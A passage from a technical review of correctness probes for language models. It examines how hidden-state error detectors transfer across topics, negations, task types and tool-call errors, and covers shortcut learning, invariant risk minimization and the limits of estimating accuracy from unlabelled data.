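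Each classifier was trained on five topics and tested on the sixth, so it couldn't succeed by learning how true sentences about a particular topic, such as cities, tend to look. For OPT-6.7b, a model from Meta, the best of the five layers tested was the 20th of 32, with an average accuracy of 71%. For Llama 2, which is about the same size, it was the 16th, with an average of 83% and a range from 69% on chemical elements to 92% on cities. Showing OPT a few labelled examples in the prompt and asking it directly whether a sentence was true gave only about 54%, against 50% for guessing.

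Azaria and Mitchell also tested the classifier on 245 sentences that OPT had generated, about half of them true. Accuracy at layer 20 dropped to 60%, from 71% on the original statements. Layer 28 was now the best at 64%, though it had been clearly worse than layer 20 on the original statements, at 65%. They had no explanation for the change.

Part of the loss in accuracy came from the cut-off of 0.5, at which the classifier labelled about 70% of the new sentences true. Using 30% of those sentences to choose a better cut-off gave 0.88 for layer 28 and raised accuracy on the remaining sentences to 71%. The AUROC for this layer, which doesn't depend on a cut-off, was 0.76, so the classifier still ranked the new sentences fairly well. But a user who kept the old cut-off would have missed many false ones.

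Negation caused a worse failure. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) rebuilt the classifier on a 33-billion-parameter Llama model and negated some of the statements, so that "The earth orbits the sun" became "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". About half of the negated statements were true. The ranges in the table cover the three layers they tried.

| Topic of the test statements | Accuracy on the originals | Accuracy on the negations | Accuracy on the negations after training on negations about the other topic |
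|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 81–83% | 37–41% | 53–60% |
| Companies | 72–77% | 43–56% | 57–63% |

An accuracy of 37% is worse than guessing, but it isn't the result of noise. Reversing all of the classifier's verdicts would have given an accuracy of 63%, so the hidden states still held some information about truth, and the classifier used it in reverse. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the classifier had learned something that correlates with truth in simple affirmative sentences. An unlucky training run probably doesn't explain this, because they kept the best of ten classifiers for each result.

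*Truth is Universal* (Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, 2024) addresses this failure with a classifier that reaches 94% accuracy on simple true and false statements and 95% on more complex lies. Orgad and colleagues cite the paper as evidence that training on diverse data helps. If so, the failure was due more to the training data than to the hidden states. Levinstein and Herrmann had added negations about only one other topic, which may be why they gained so little. But repairing a probe with more diverse training data requires knowing which kind of sentence is missing.

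### From trivia to other questions

Azaria and Mitchell's classifier mostly judged sentences the model had not written. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues predicted whether a model would answer a question correctly, and tested a change of topic on a larger scale. They fitted probes on trivia questions for six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, then tested the probes on five other datasets without refitting.

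Three of these datasets require factual knowledge: the birth years of notable people, the countries that cities belong to, and the winners of Olympic gold medals. The fourth consists of simple sums, such as "What is 5 plus 2?". The last, GSM8K, consists of school math word problems that take several steps to solve. The table gives AUROC.

| Model | Trivia (in distribution) | Birth years | Cities | Medals | Simple sums | GSM8K |
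|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.86 | 0.53 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.50 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.59 | 0.84 | 0.60 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 32B | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.64 | 0.85 | 0.55 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.88 | 0.65 | 0.78 | 0.58 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.84 | 0.67 | 0.84 | 0.58 |

In five of the six models, the trivia probe predicted errors about cities better than errors on trivia. This is probably because right and wrong answers are easier to tell apart on some sets of questions than on others. Cities range from world-famous to obscure, and a model's knowledge of them probably varies in the same way. A distribution shift doesn't have to lower a probe's AUROC, and the experiment with lists of cities and countries showed the same for output confidence.

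Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues compared the probe with two other predictors. One was the confidence the model stated when asked. The other was a classifier that used an embedding of the question text, produced by a separate OpenAI model, instead of the model's hidden states. They trained it on the trivia questions to predict which ones the model would get right.

On trivia, the text classifier beat the probe for five of the six models. For Llama 3.1 8B, for example, its AUROC was 0.85 and the probe's was 0.80. On simple sums, the text classifier fell to between 0.34 and 0.53, while the probe stayed at 0.78 or above. Choosing the predictor that did better on trivia would therefore usually have meant choosing the one that failed on sums. Over the three knowledge datasets and the sums, the probe had the highest AUROC in 22 of 24 cases. The text classifier did better on medals for Qwen, and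 stated confidence did better on sums for the 70-billion-parameter Llama, reaching 0.91.

They describe the failure on GSM8K as a failure to generalise to mathematical reasoning. This is more accurate than saying that the probe fails on mathematics, because it worked well on sums. Kadavath and colleagues likewise found that their predictor, also trained only on trivia, ranked arithmetic questions very well. Numerical answers can't be the cause either, because birth years and sums are also numbers. GSM8K differs in that the model has to work out which steps to take and carry them out in order.

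The hidden states do contain a signal about success on GSM8K, because a probe fitted on some GSM8K problems predicted errors on others reasonably well, but it used a different direction. The directions that Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues fitted on the smaller datasets were mostly close to perpendicular, apart from a few pairs such as cities and birth years. Moving a hidden state along one direction doesn't change its score on a perpendicular one.

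Training the probe on more trivia questions didn't help it on GSM8K, where it stayed near chance at every training size. On trivia, it already worked well with 160 training questions, and with 2,560 it matched the result from all 48,540.

The GSM8K result may not apply when models write out their working. The models solved only 11 to 44% of the problems, which is low for models of this size when they do so, so they presumably answered straight away. A probe that reads the hidden states during or after the working has more information to use. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues suggest testing this next.

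### Transfer between ten datasets

A probe that still works on new questions may not add any information beyond output confidence. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues didn't compare their probe with token probabilities because they wanted to predict errors before the model produced any tokens. Orgad and colleagues did make this comparison, and the transfer between datasets looks much less impressive in light of it.

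The tasks in their ten datasets include recalling facts (such as who played a certain role in a film), finding an answer in a passage, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, solving mathematics problems, and judging whether a film review is positive. They fitted a probe on each dataset and tested it on all the others.

Orgad and colleagues' test favoured the probes in two ways. For each test dataset, they used the token and layer that worked best on that same dataset. They also treated any AUROC below 0.5 as if the scores had been reversed, so an AUROC of 0.2 became 0.8. Someone applying a probe to unlabelled data doesn't know which layer works best there or whether to reverse the scores. On Levinstein and Herrmann's negated facts, knowing whether to reverse the scores would have determined whether the probe worked.

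When Orgad and colleagues tested probes on datasets other than the one they were trained on, most had an AUROC above 0.5, but they seldom did better than the lowest logit among the answer tokens. In distribution, the probe for Mistral-7b-instruct had beaten this logit score on all ten datasets, by between 0.07 and 0.39 AUROC. Most of the probe's advantage over the logit score was therefore specific to the dataset it was trained on.

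The exceptions were mostly pairs of datasets that call for similar skills. Probes transferred among three datasets that test factual recall, and among three that test common sense. Orgad and colleagues conclude that models have many signals of truthfulness, each tied to a skill, rather than one universal signal. They advise caution when using a trained error detector in a new setting.

The evidence for transfer is stronger for factual recall than for common sense. For Mistral-7b-instruct, the logit score had an AUROC of 0.74 to 0.77 on the factual datasets, so a probe had to predict errors well to beat it. On the common-sense datasets, the score's AUROC was close to chance, at 0.48 to 0.54, so even a weak probe could beat it. The explanation by skill is also incomplete. For example, transfer between trivia and mathematics was better in one direction than the other, and Orgad and colleagues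 could not explain why.

In the experiments on trivia and on the ten datasets, probes trained on one kind of factual question also worked on others. These experiments don't show how much of the probes' success on cities and birth years a user could have matched with output confidence alone. Even if output confidence could match most of it, a probe on the last prompt token would still have the advantage of warning the user before the model answers.

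### New types of error

The model can also make a kind of mistake that was missing from the probe's training data, even when the questions stay the same. *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* tests this for tool calls, in which a model writes a command for another program, such as a request for a weather forecast. The researchers ran 18 models on 750 tasks each and excluded the four models that made the most errors. They read the hidden state at the last token of the call.

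They sorted the errors into six types and divided these into two groups:

| Group A | Group B |
|---|---|
| A wrong value, such as the wrong city | A value of the wrong type, such as text in place of a number |
| A missing parameter | An invented tool or parameter |
| A syntax error | A call when none was needed |

The researchers trained one probe to distinguish correct tool calls from the errors in group A, then tested it on unseen correct calls and the errors in group B. They did the reverse with another probe. In both directions, the AUROC was above 0.75 for many of the models, and it was 0.05 to 0.1 higher for models with 70 billion parameters than for those with about 8 billion. The researchers conclude that the probes learned features of incorrect tool calls in general. The results were similar when they swapped wrong values and values of the wrong type between the two groups.

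The test includes six types of error but mostly measures transfer between two of them. In each of the four largest models, group B contained only 25 to 32 errors, 71% to 94% of which were values of the wrong type. Wrong values dominated group A in most models. The second division also put these two common types in opposite groups. The results are therefore good evidence that a probe can carry over between wrong values and wrong types, but they provide little information about rare errors such as unnecessary calls.

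This is also a smaller change than a new dataset, because only the errors were new. The correct calls in the test came from the same benchmark as those in the training data, in the same format, and the probe read them at the same position, so whatever it had learned about correct calls still applied.

Even without new types of error, the probes would raise a troublesome number of false alarms. When set to catch 90% of errors, probes on the 70-billion-parameter models wrongly flagged about 34% of correct calls on average, and probes on the smaller models flagged 50 to 60%. If one call in ten is wrong, fewer than one in four alarms would be correct, even with the larger models.

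Some errors within a single task are also harder to detect than others. Orgad and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each trivia question and sorted the questions by the pattern of answers. Asked which town in southeast Wales became a World Heritage Site in 2000, Mistral-7b-instruct answered "Caerleon" 29 times and "Blaenavon", which is correct, once. Probes trained to identify questions with one dominant wrong answer had an AUROC of only 0.59 to 0.67, depending on the model, compared with 0.84 to 0.90 for questions with more than ten different answers. Checking whether several answers agree also misses errors that the model repeats consistently, so on trivia a probe may miss many of the same errors. On the pronoun test, probes detected consistent errors much better, with an AUROC of 0.79 to 0.90.

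### Comparing the shifts

The table compares the main transfer tests. Accuracy and AUROC are on different scales, but guessing gives 50% accuracy or an AUROC of 0.5 in every row except the last.

| What changed | Fitted on | Tested on | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic | Statements on five topics | Statements on a sixth | 71% or 83% accuracy, depending on the model |
| Topic | Trivia | Birth years and cities | AUROC 0.68–0.88 |
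| Topic | Trivia | Olympic medals | AUROC 0.59–0.77 |
| Type of error | Tool calls with some types of error | Tool calls with other types | AUROC above 0.75 for many models |
| Source of the sentences | Prepared statements | Sentences by the model itself | 56–64% accuracy with the old cut-off |
| Negation | Affirmative statements | Negated statements | 37–56% accuracy |
| Kind of reasoning | Trivia | GSM8K | AUROC 0.50–0.60 |
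| Task | One of ten datasets | Another of the ten | Seldom better than the logit score |

The visible difference between training and test inputs poorly predicts whether a probe will fail. A probe fitted on trivia, such as a question about Hindu scripture, also worked on sums like "What is 5 plus 2?" But a classifier's accuracy fell from over 80% to below 50% when sentences were negated, a change as small as adding "doesn't" to a sentence about the earth and the sun.

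The kind of task the model performs is a better guide to whether a probe will transfer. Recalling a birth year is similar to recalling which country a city is in, and simple sums may also be close to recall for a model that has seen them many times. A problem with several steps is a different kind of task. Negation fits this pattern less well, because a model needs the same fact to judge "The earth orbits the sun" and its denial, but the denial reverses the relation between the fact and the label.

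The effect of answer format is harder to isolate. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues' probes still worked when the answers changed from names to years and numbers, but all of these are short, open answers. In the ten-dataset experiment, the tasks with a fixed set of answers, such as "positive" and "negative" for film reviews, also require different skills from trivia. When a probe fails to transfer between trivia and these tasks, either the answer format or the skills required could be responsible.

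Labelling new examples is a practical remedy if one knows that the inputs have changed. A simple probe worked well when fitted on only about 160 trivia questions, and probes fitted on the other datasets generally worked on those datasets. But a probe produces a score for any hidden state, without indicating whether the input is of a new kind. When Levinstein and Herrmann's classifier was applied to negated sentences, only the labels showed that its scores were reversed.

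## How a correlation with correctness breaks when inputs change

Fitting a correctness predictor amounts to estimating how often past outputs with a given feature value were correct. The predictor then applies those rates to new outputs. This can fail in three ways, which require different fixes.

New inputs may produce feature values unlike any in the training data. A linear probe still scores them because its flat boundary extends without limit, but there were no training examples in that region to determine where the boundary should run. The scores may still be accurate, but only by luck or because the pattern in the training data continues there.

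The correlation between the feature and correctness may also change while the feature's values stay similar to those seen before. This probably happened when Levinstein and Herrmann negated some of their statements, and scores that had accompanied true statements often accompanied false ones.

Finally, the model may begin to fail for new reasons that the feature never tracked. If a detector again flags 80% of errors and 20% of correct outputs, but does so using a single feature, its AUROC is 0.80. If half of all errors are then of a new kind, which the feature flags no more often than correct outputs, it catches only 50% of errors and its AUROC drops to 0.65, although it responds to the old errors exactly as before. This may be why trivia probes fail on GSM8K, the school math problems. A probe that distinguishes known facts from unknown ones is of little help when the model knows all the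 facts but takes a wrong step.

Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, give a way to measure such failures in any prediction model. Let P be the old population and Q the new one, and let R_P(x) and R_Q(x) be the predictor's average loss on inputs of type x in each. They define a third, shared distribution S, which is concentrated on inputs common in both populations. The increase in loss is then the sum of three terms:

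(E_S[R_P] − E_P[R_P]) + E_S[R_Q − R_P] + (E_Q[R_Q] − E_S[R_Q])

The first term is large when familiar inputs that were always hard become more common. The second is large when the link between familiar inputs and their outcomes has changed. The third is large when the predictor does badly on inputs that were rare or absent in the old data. In one example, a model that predicts whether people have a job was 70% accurate in West Virginia, where it was trained, and 61% accurate in Maryland. If accuracy fell only because Maryland has more people of the kinds that were hard to predict, reweighting the old data may be enough. If people with the same characteristics are more or less likely to have a job in Maryland, the model needs new labels or additional features. If Maryland has kinds of people that West Virginia lacks, someone has to collect data on them.

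For a correctness predictor, x is the feature and the outcome is whether the output is right. The formula doesn't distinguish a changed link from a new cause of error, because both alter how often outputs with a given feature value are right. Refitting on new labels is enough to correct a changed link, but it can't recover information about a new cause of error if the feature doesn't contain it. An average can also hide a failure that affects only some inputs, so *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) looks for subgroups in which performance has dropped sharply.

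### A worked example with two features

A small example shows how much less accurate a predictor can become when the link between a feature and correctness changes. Suppose half of a model's outputs are correct, and a predictor can use two features, each of which labels an output "right" or "wrong". The stable feature is correct 80% of the time, and the shortcut feature 90% of the time. The two features are independent given whether the output is right.

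The best way to combine the two features is to weight each by its log-odds, which is ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 for the stable feature and ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20 for the shortcut. Each feature adds its weight to the score when it indicates "right" and subtracts it when it indicates "wrong". With enough data, logistic regression would learn weights in the same proportion. After the inputs change, the shortcut agrees with the truth only 40% of the time.

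| Stable feature | Shortcut | Score | Correct outputs, before | Wrong outputs, before | Correct outputs, after | Wrong outputs, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | 3.58 | 72% | 2% | 32% | 12% |
| wrong | right | 0.81 | 18% | 8% | 8% | 48% |
| right | wrong | −0.81 | 8% | 18% | 48% | 8% |
| wrong | wrong | −3.58 | 2% | 72% | 12% | 32% |

The 72% in the first row is 0.8 × 0.9, and the other shares are calculated the same way. The AUROC is the sum, over all rows, of each row's share of correct outputs times the share of wrong outputs with a lower score, counting ties as half. In the first row, 98% of wrong outputs score lower and 2% tie, so the second factor is 0.98 + 0.02/2 = 0.99.

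Before: 0.72 × 0.99 + 0.18 × 0.94 + 0.08 × 0.81 + 0.02 × 0.36 = 0.954

After: 0.32 × 0.94 + 0.08 × 0.64 + 0.48 × 0.36 + 0.12 × 0.16 = 0.544

The stable feature alone has an AUROC of 0.80 both before and after the shift. The combined predictor loses its advantage in the two middle rows, where the features disagree and the score follows the shortcut. The shift increases the share of outputs on which the features disagree from 26% to 56%, and reduces the shortcut's accuracy on those outputs from 69% to 14%.

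It doesn't follow that one should always drop a shortcut. If the shortcut agrees with the truth at a rate q, the AUROC of the combined predictor is

q² + 1.6 q (1 − q)

because the shortcut alone puts a pair of outputs in the right order with probability q², and when it reads the same for both, the stable feature decides with an AUROC of 0.80. This is higher than 0.80 as long as q is above two-thirds. Someone who expects the shortcut to weaken only slightly should keep it. But it does harm well before it becomes misleading. At q = 0.5 it is pure noise, and the combined predictor has an AUROC of 0.65 because it still gives that noise the larger weight. With enough labelled outputs from after the shift to q = 0.4, one could refit the weights and reach 0.83, slightly better than the stable feature alone, by giving the shortcut a negative weight.

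The problem doesn't show up in the original data. A researcher who compares the two features there, as researchers compare layers when they fit a probe, finds 0.90 for the shortcut and 0.80 for the other feature, and so picks the shortcut. Held-out examples from the same source support that choice, and testing on more of them only makes the researcher more confident in it. Huang and colleagues criticize causal-agnostic probing on these grounds, because a researcher who doesn't know what a feature does in the model can rely only on the probe's accuracy on the available data. In their tests, one probe's AUROC fell to 0.444 after a shift, which is worse than guessing.

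Accuracy on the original data does sometimes predict accuracy after a shift, though. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) reports experiments on handwritten digits whose colours are weakly linked to their labels. When few training labels were wrong, classifiers that did better on the original data also did better after the link weakened. When many were wrong, the relation reversed. On satellite images, stopping training before the classifier had fitted all the wrong labels prevented this reversal. Labels for correctness probes can also be wrong, as when Orgad and colleagues' matching rule marked some correct answers as incorrect.

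### Why training uses shortcuts it doesn't need

In the worked example, the shortcut adds information that the stable feature lacks, so using it is the best policy until the inputs change. Models often learn to use a shortcut even when a stable feature predicts the label perfectly, and *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) explains why.

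The standard example is a classifier that has to tell cows from camels. The animal's shape is enough to tell them apart, but most cows in the training photographs stand on grass and most camels on sand, so the classifier relies on the background. Nagarajan and colleagues studied how linear classifiers learn such shortcuts, using tasks made as easy as possible. The stable features, like the animal's shape, fully determine the label and have the same distribution in every environment. The shortcut feature, like the background, has only two values, is independent of the stable features given the label, and is given to the classifier as a separate input. They found two reasons why training still produces classifiers that use the shortcut.

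One reason is geometric. When a flat boundary can separate the two classes, long training by gradient descent leads towards the max-margin classifier, the one with the smallest weights that still puts every example at a margin of at least 1 on the correct side. In the image data they examined, the stable features need larger weights the more examples there are to separate. A shortcut splits the training set into a majority, where it matches the label, and a minority, where it doesn't. The classifier could separate everything with the stable features, using weights of total size ‖w_all‖. But it can get by with smaller weights if it uses the shortcut for the majority and needs the stable features only for the minority, which takes weights of size ‖w_min‖. With r = ‖w_min‖ / ‖w_all‖ and shortcut values of +1 and −1, the weight on the shortcut satisfies

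1 − 2√r ≤ w_shortcut ≤ 1/r − 1

If r is 0.04, the weight is at least 0.6. Reversing the shortcut on an example where it matched the label lowers its margin by twice the weight, or at least 1.2, so the model misclassifies an example that had a margin of 1. As the shortcut becomes less correlated with the label, the minority grows, r approaches 1 and the weight approaches zero.

The other reason is statistical and arises because training stops after a finite time. At the start, every example affects the weights about equally, so the first steps move the shortcut's weight in proportion to 2p − 1, where p is the share of examples in which the shortcut matches the label. Later steps can undo this, but they get smaller as the loss falls. Even on data where the max-margin classifier ignores the shortcut, the trained classifier's reliance on it declines only in proportion to 1/ln t, where t is the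 training time. Halving that reliance requires squaring the training time, for example from a thousand steps to a million.

To isolate this effect, Nagarajan and colleagues built a set of images in which the shortcut did not predict the label, then duplicated the images in which the shortcut matched the label until they outnumbered the rest ten to one. Duplicates leave the geometry unchanged, yet neural networks trained on the enlarged set relied more on the shortcut. Nagarajan and colleagues also proved that, for linear classifiers on the easy tasks, the shortcut has no lasting influence if both imbalances are absent.

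*Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (Puli, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) is closer to the case of a correctness probe because it uses ordinary logistic regression. Each of the 1,000 training examples had 300 entries. One was the label itself, one was a shortcut that matched the label 90% of the time, and the rest were noise. The shortcut was ten times larger than the label entry, so a small weight on it had a large effect. In the test data, the shortcut matched the label only 10% of the time. The classifier got every training example right but fewer than 40% of the test examples, because it used the shortcut for most of the training examples and memorised the noise in the others.

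This happened despite the usual precautions of having fewer weights than training examples and of penalizing large weights, as is done for correctness probes. Puli and colleagues propose changing the loss so that it starts to rise again once an example is far enough on the correct side. This pushes all examples towards the same margin, and in their linear task the only classifier with equal margins is the one that uses the stable feature alone. The new losses also reduced reliance on shortcuts in several vision and language tasks, without needing labels for the shortcuts.

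The argument for this remedy assumes that some feature predicts the label perfectly. Researchers have found no such feature for a language model's correctness. In the worked example, both features are sometimes wrong, so equal margins are impossible. The problem is therefore harder for a correctness probe, because even a training method without these biases would use a shortcut that predicts correctness well on the original data.

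### Relations that hold across environments

Comparing data gathered under different conditions, such as different places or times, can reveal a shortcut. Researchers call each set of conditions an environment. A relation that holds in several environments is more likely to hold in a new one than a relation that varies between them.

*Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015) states that the distribution of a target variable given all its direct causes stays the same when someone intervenes on any variables except the target itself. Omitting a direct cause, or replacing it with an indirect one, can break this guarantee.

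Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, give an example in which the effect of a variable predicts it better than its cause does. X₁ causes Y, and Y causes X₂:

Y = X₁ + noise with variance σ²

X₂ = Y + noise with variance 1

X₁ also has variance σ², which differs between environments. The best weight for predicting Y from X₁ alone is 1 in every environment. The best weights for predicting Y from both variables are 1/(σ² + 1) for X₁ and σ²/(σ² + 1) for X₂. With σ² = 10, X₁, the cause of Y, gets a weight of 0.09 and X₂, the effect, gets 0.91. With σ² = 0.1, these weights are reversed. A predictor fitted on both variables where σ² is 10 or 20 therefore relies almost entirely on X₂. If something then sets X₂ to a million regardless of Y, its predictions become absurd, while a predictor that uses only X₁ is unaffected.

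Their training method, invariant risk minimization (IRM), looks for a representation of the input for which the same classifier is optimal in every training environment. They tested it on coloured images of handwritten digits, in a set-up much like the worked example above. The label agreed with the digit 75% of the time. It agreed with the colour 80% of the time in one training environment, 90% in the other and 10% in the test environment.

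*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) reduces this problem to two binary features and works out the ideal solutions. A model trained in the ordinary way on the pooled data predicts from the colour and is wrong on 90% of the test cases. A model trained with IRM predicts from the digit and is wrong on 25%, the same error rate as in training.

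They also found that the practical version of IRM can do worse than ordinary training. In their example, the digit agreed with the label 90% of the time in both training environments, while the colour agreed 80% of the time in one and 75% in the other. When the link between colour and label was reversed in the test, the average loss was 0.18 for ideal IRM, 0.28 for ordinary training and 0.38 for the limiting form of practical IRM, which restricts the final classifier to a linear one. Under this restriction, some predictors that use the colour still satisfy the method's condition. Adding more environments in which the colour agreed with the label more than 72% of the time didn't help. Small sampling errors can cause a different failure, because relations that are the same in all environments look slightly different in the data.

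Invariance training may also need many environments. In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) analysed a model in which some features have a fixed relation to the label and others have a varying one. In the linear case, IRM finds the right predictor only if there are more training environments than varying features. A hidden state with 4,000 entries could easily carry hundreds of varying features, while Orgad and colleagues had ten datasets, one of the broader collections for correctness probes. For the non-linear case, Rosenfeld and colleagues proved that a predictor can be almost perfect by IRM's criterion and still behave like an ordinarily trained one on data far from the training environments. If the varying relations are reversed in that data, the predictor gets almost every example wrong.

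Experiments also give little reason to prefer such methods. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, compared specialised algorithms with ordinary training on seven datasets, each drawn from several environments. When they implemented ordinary training carefully, it matched the best published results. They also argue that a method is incomplete unless it specifies how to choose among trained models, because the usual way, picking the model that does best on held-out data, still requires deciding which data to hold out.

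These failures count against methods that try to learn invariance from a few environments more than against the principle that causal relations are more stable. In language models, researchers can test directly whether a feature has a causal role. Interventions like those of Huang and colleagues are much better evidence of such a role than a correlation that happened to hold in two datasets.

Huang and colleagues' procedure doesn't meet the conditions of the guarantee by Peters and colleagues. The intervention identifies a cause of the model's answer, but the prediction target is whether that answer is correct, which also depends on the question. The procedure also doesn't identify every cause, since Huang and colleagues acknowledge that parts of the input affect the answer to some extent without acting through the causal feature. And a new cause of error amounts to an intervention on the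 target, which the guarantee excludes. The principle is still a reason to expect causal features to stay predictive longer, but only experiments can show whether they do.

### What unlabelled data can't reveal

People who use a correctness predictor usually have many new outputs and few or no labels for them. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proved in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that, in general, unlabelled outputs are not enough to tell whether a classifier still works. This applies to a correctness predictor because it is a classifier with two labels, "right" and "wrong".

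Even if we know the full distribution of inputs and labels in the old data and the full distribution of inputs in the new data, we can determine a classifier's accuracy on the new data only if we make a further assumption that settles how labels depend on inputs there. To see why, suppose two hypotheses about the new labels both fit everything we know but differ for some inputs. Suppose also that, on exactly those inputs, a classifier always outputs a label that is more likely under the second hypothesis than under the first. Its error rate is higher if the first hypothesis is true, and we can't tell from the data which hypothesis is true.

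The two-feature example shows how large the difference can be. After the shift, unlabelled outputs reveal that the features disagree 56% of the time instead of 26%, so a user can tell that something has changed. At least two explanations fit:

| | Stable feature agrees with the truth | Shortcut agrees with the truth | Features disagree | AUROC of the combined predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The shortcut has failed | 80% | 40% | 56% | 0.544 |
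| The "stable" feature has failed | 42.5% | 90% | 56% | 0.887 |

The predictor is nearly useless under one explanation and works well under the other. Each of the four combinations of readings has the same frequency under both, so no amount of unlabelled data can show which explanation is right, and calling one of the features stable was an assumption about the shift.

Even a few labels would help a lot in telling the two explanations apart. If a user takes every score above zero to mean "right", the predictions are correct 40% of the time under the first explanation and 90% under the second. Among 20 outputs checked by hand, about 8 predictions would be correct under the first explanation and about 18 under the second.

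Without labels for the new inputs, an estimate of accuracy depends on how we assume the data has changed. One assumption is covariate shift, where the mix of inputs changes but the probability of each label for a given input stays the same. Another is label shift, where the mix of labels changes but the distribution of inputs within each label stays the same. Under either assumption, we can estimate the new accuracy by reweighting old labelled examples. Garg and colleagues constructed a simple case in which both assumptions fit the same data but always give different error rates, so any method that is right under one must be wrong under the other.

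Average thresholded confidence is a practical method for estimating a classifier's error rate on new data. It sets a confidence threshold so that the share of old examples below it equals the classifier's error rate on the old data. The share of new examples below the same threshold is the estimate. On newly collected photographs for ImageNet, a large image benchmark, the estimate was off by 0.8 percentage points on average. It was much worse when the new images showed subtypes missing from the training data. On one set of object categories, the estimate was off by an average of 10.3 points with familiar subtypes and 18.3 with new ones.

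A simplified model with one stable and one shortcut feature helps explain both results. If the shift changes only how often the shortcut matches the label, the method estimates accuracy correctly. If the stable feature's values also move closer to the boundary between the classes, more examples become hard to classify and the method overestimates accuracy.

The impossibility result also applies to causal features, because a predictor uses them like any other measurement of the model's run. But they rely on a more plausible assumption. Huang and colleagues assume that a model that consistently gets a task right solves it systematically, and that an answer produced another way is unlikely to be right. This assumption can also be false, but it is easier to believe than the assumption that a direction found in trivia questions will keep its meaning on other inputs.

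In PriceTag, for example, a typo might lead the model to read a price of 15 as 5. The model would then compare the wrong number with the lower bound, correctly conclude that 5 is too low, and answer no. A counterfactual simulation would copy the result of that comparison into other runs, and they would also answer no. The wrong answer would get a high score because the mechanism worked as usual and the error happened before it.

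## What probes pick up instead of correctness

The shortcut in the two-feature example was invented, but researchers have found real ones in correctness probes. The training labels record only whether each output was right, so a probe can learn to use anything in the hidden state that usually accompanies a right answer, such as signs that the model would stand by the answer, that the subject is familiar, or that the question is easy. To test whether a probe relies on one of these features, researchers need examples where that feature would predict the wrong label.

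### The model's own judgement

A model's judgement of its own answers is often accurate, so a probe that detects this judgement can appear to detect correctness. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, separated judgement from correctness. Lu sampled eight answers to each question from a model, kept the questions that had both right and wrong answers, and paired one right answer with one wrong answer for each. The same model then judged whether each answer was correct, yes or no. Lu kept a pair only if the model's confidence was at least 70% for both judgements.

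In Lu's example, a model answers that 14 × 14 is 197 and then gives a probability of 0.86 to "yes, that is correct". This is a wrong answer that the model endorses. There are four groups in all:

| | Model endorses the answer | Model rejects the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | A | B |
| Wrong answer | C | D |

Correctness and the model's judgement agree in groups A and D, so only B and C, where they conflict, can show which of the two a score follows. A score that follows correctness should rank B above C, and one that follows the model's judgement should do the reverse.

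Lu recorded the hidden state at the last token of the answer, before the model received the request to judge it. With μ for the average hidden state of a group, Lu defined three directions:

w_mixed = μ_A − μ_D

w_self = ½ [(μ_A − μ_B) + (μ_C − μ_D)]

w_correct = ½ [(μ_A − μ_C) + (μ_B − μ_D)]

The self-judgement direction, w_self, compares endorsed answers with rejected ones, once among right answers and once among wrong ones. The correctness direction, w_correct, compares right answers with wrong ones, once among endorsed answers and once among rejected ones. When we add the two directions, μ_B and μ_C cancel, leaving the mixed direction, μ_A − μ_D. A researcher who had only examples from A (right and endorsed) and D (wrong and rejected) would get this sum and couldn't separate it into the two directions.

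Subtracting the two directions instead gives μ_C − μ_B. The average gap between the two conflict groups, when the mixed direction scores them, is therefore

(μ_C − μ_B) · w_mixed = ‖w_self‖² − ‖w_correct‖²

The mixed direction scores wrong answers that the model endorses higher, on average, than right answers that it rejects whenever judgement shifts the hidden state more than correctness does. Suppose a hidden state has two entries, where being right adds 1 to the first and being endorsed adds 3 to the second. The group averages are then (1, 3) for A, (1, 0) for B, (0, 3) for C and (0, 0) for D. The mixed direction is (1, 3), so the groups score 10, 1, 9 and 0. It separates A from D perfectly, but it scores the wrong answers in C far above the right answers in B.

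Lu tested this on four instruction-tuned models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, using mathematics problems and questions about which actor played a film role. Lu fitted the directions on one subject and tested them on the conflicts in the other. The last column gives results for a direction fitted on correctness labels alone, the average right answer minus the average wrong one, which is also how Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues built their probe. All figures are AUROCs averaged over the middle-to-late layers.

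| Model | Fitted on | Tested on | Self-judgement direction: endorsed above rejected | Correctness direction: right above wrong | Correctness labels only: endorsed above rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Mathematics | Films | 0.750 | 0.300 | 0.722 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Films | Mathematics | 0.670 | 0.368 | 0.653 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Mathematics | Films | 0.823 | 0.222 | 0.794 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Films | Mathematics | 0.572 | 0.434 | 0.567 |
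| Qwen2.5-14B | Mathematics | Films | 0.708 | 0.286 | 0.721 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Films | Mathematics | 0.781 | 0.215 | 0.788 |
| OLMo-3-7B | Mathematics | Films | 0.928 | 0.167 | 0.874 |
| OLMo-3-7B | Films | Mathematics | 0.776 | 0.441 | 0.686 |

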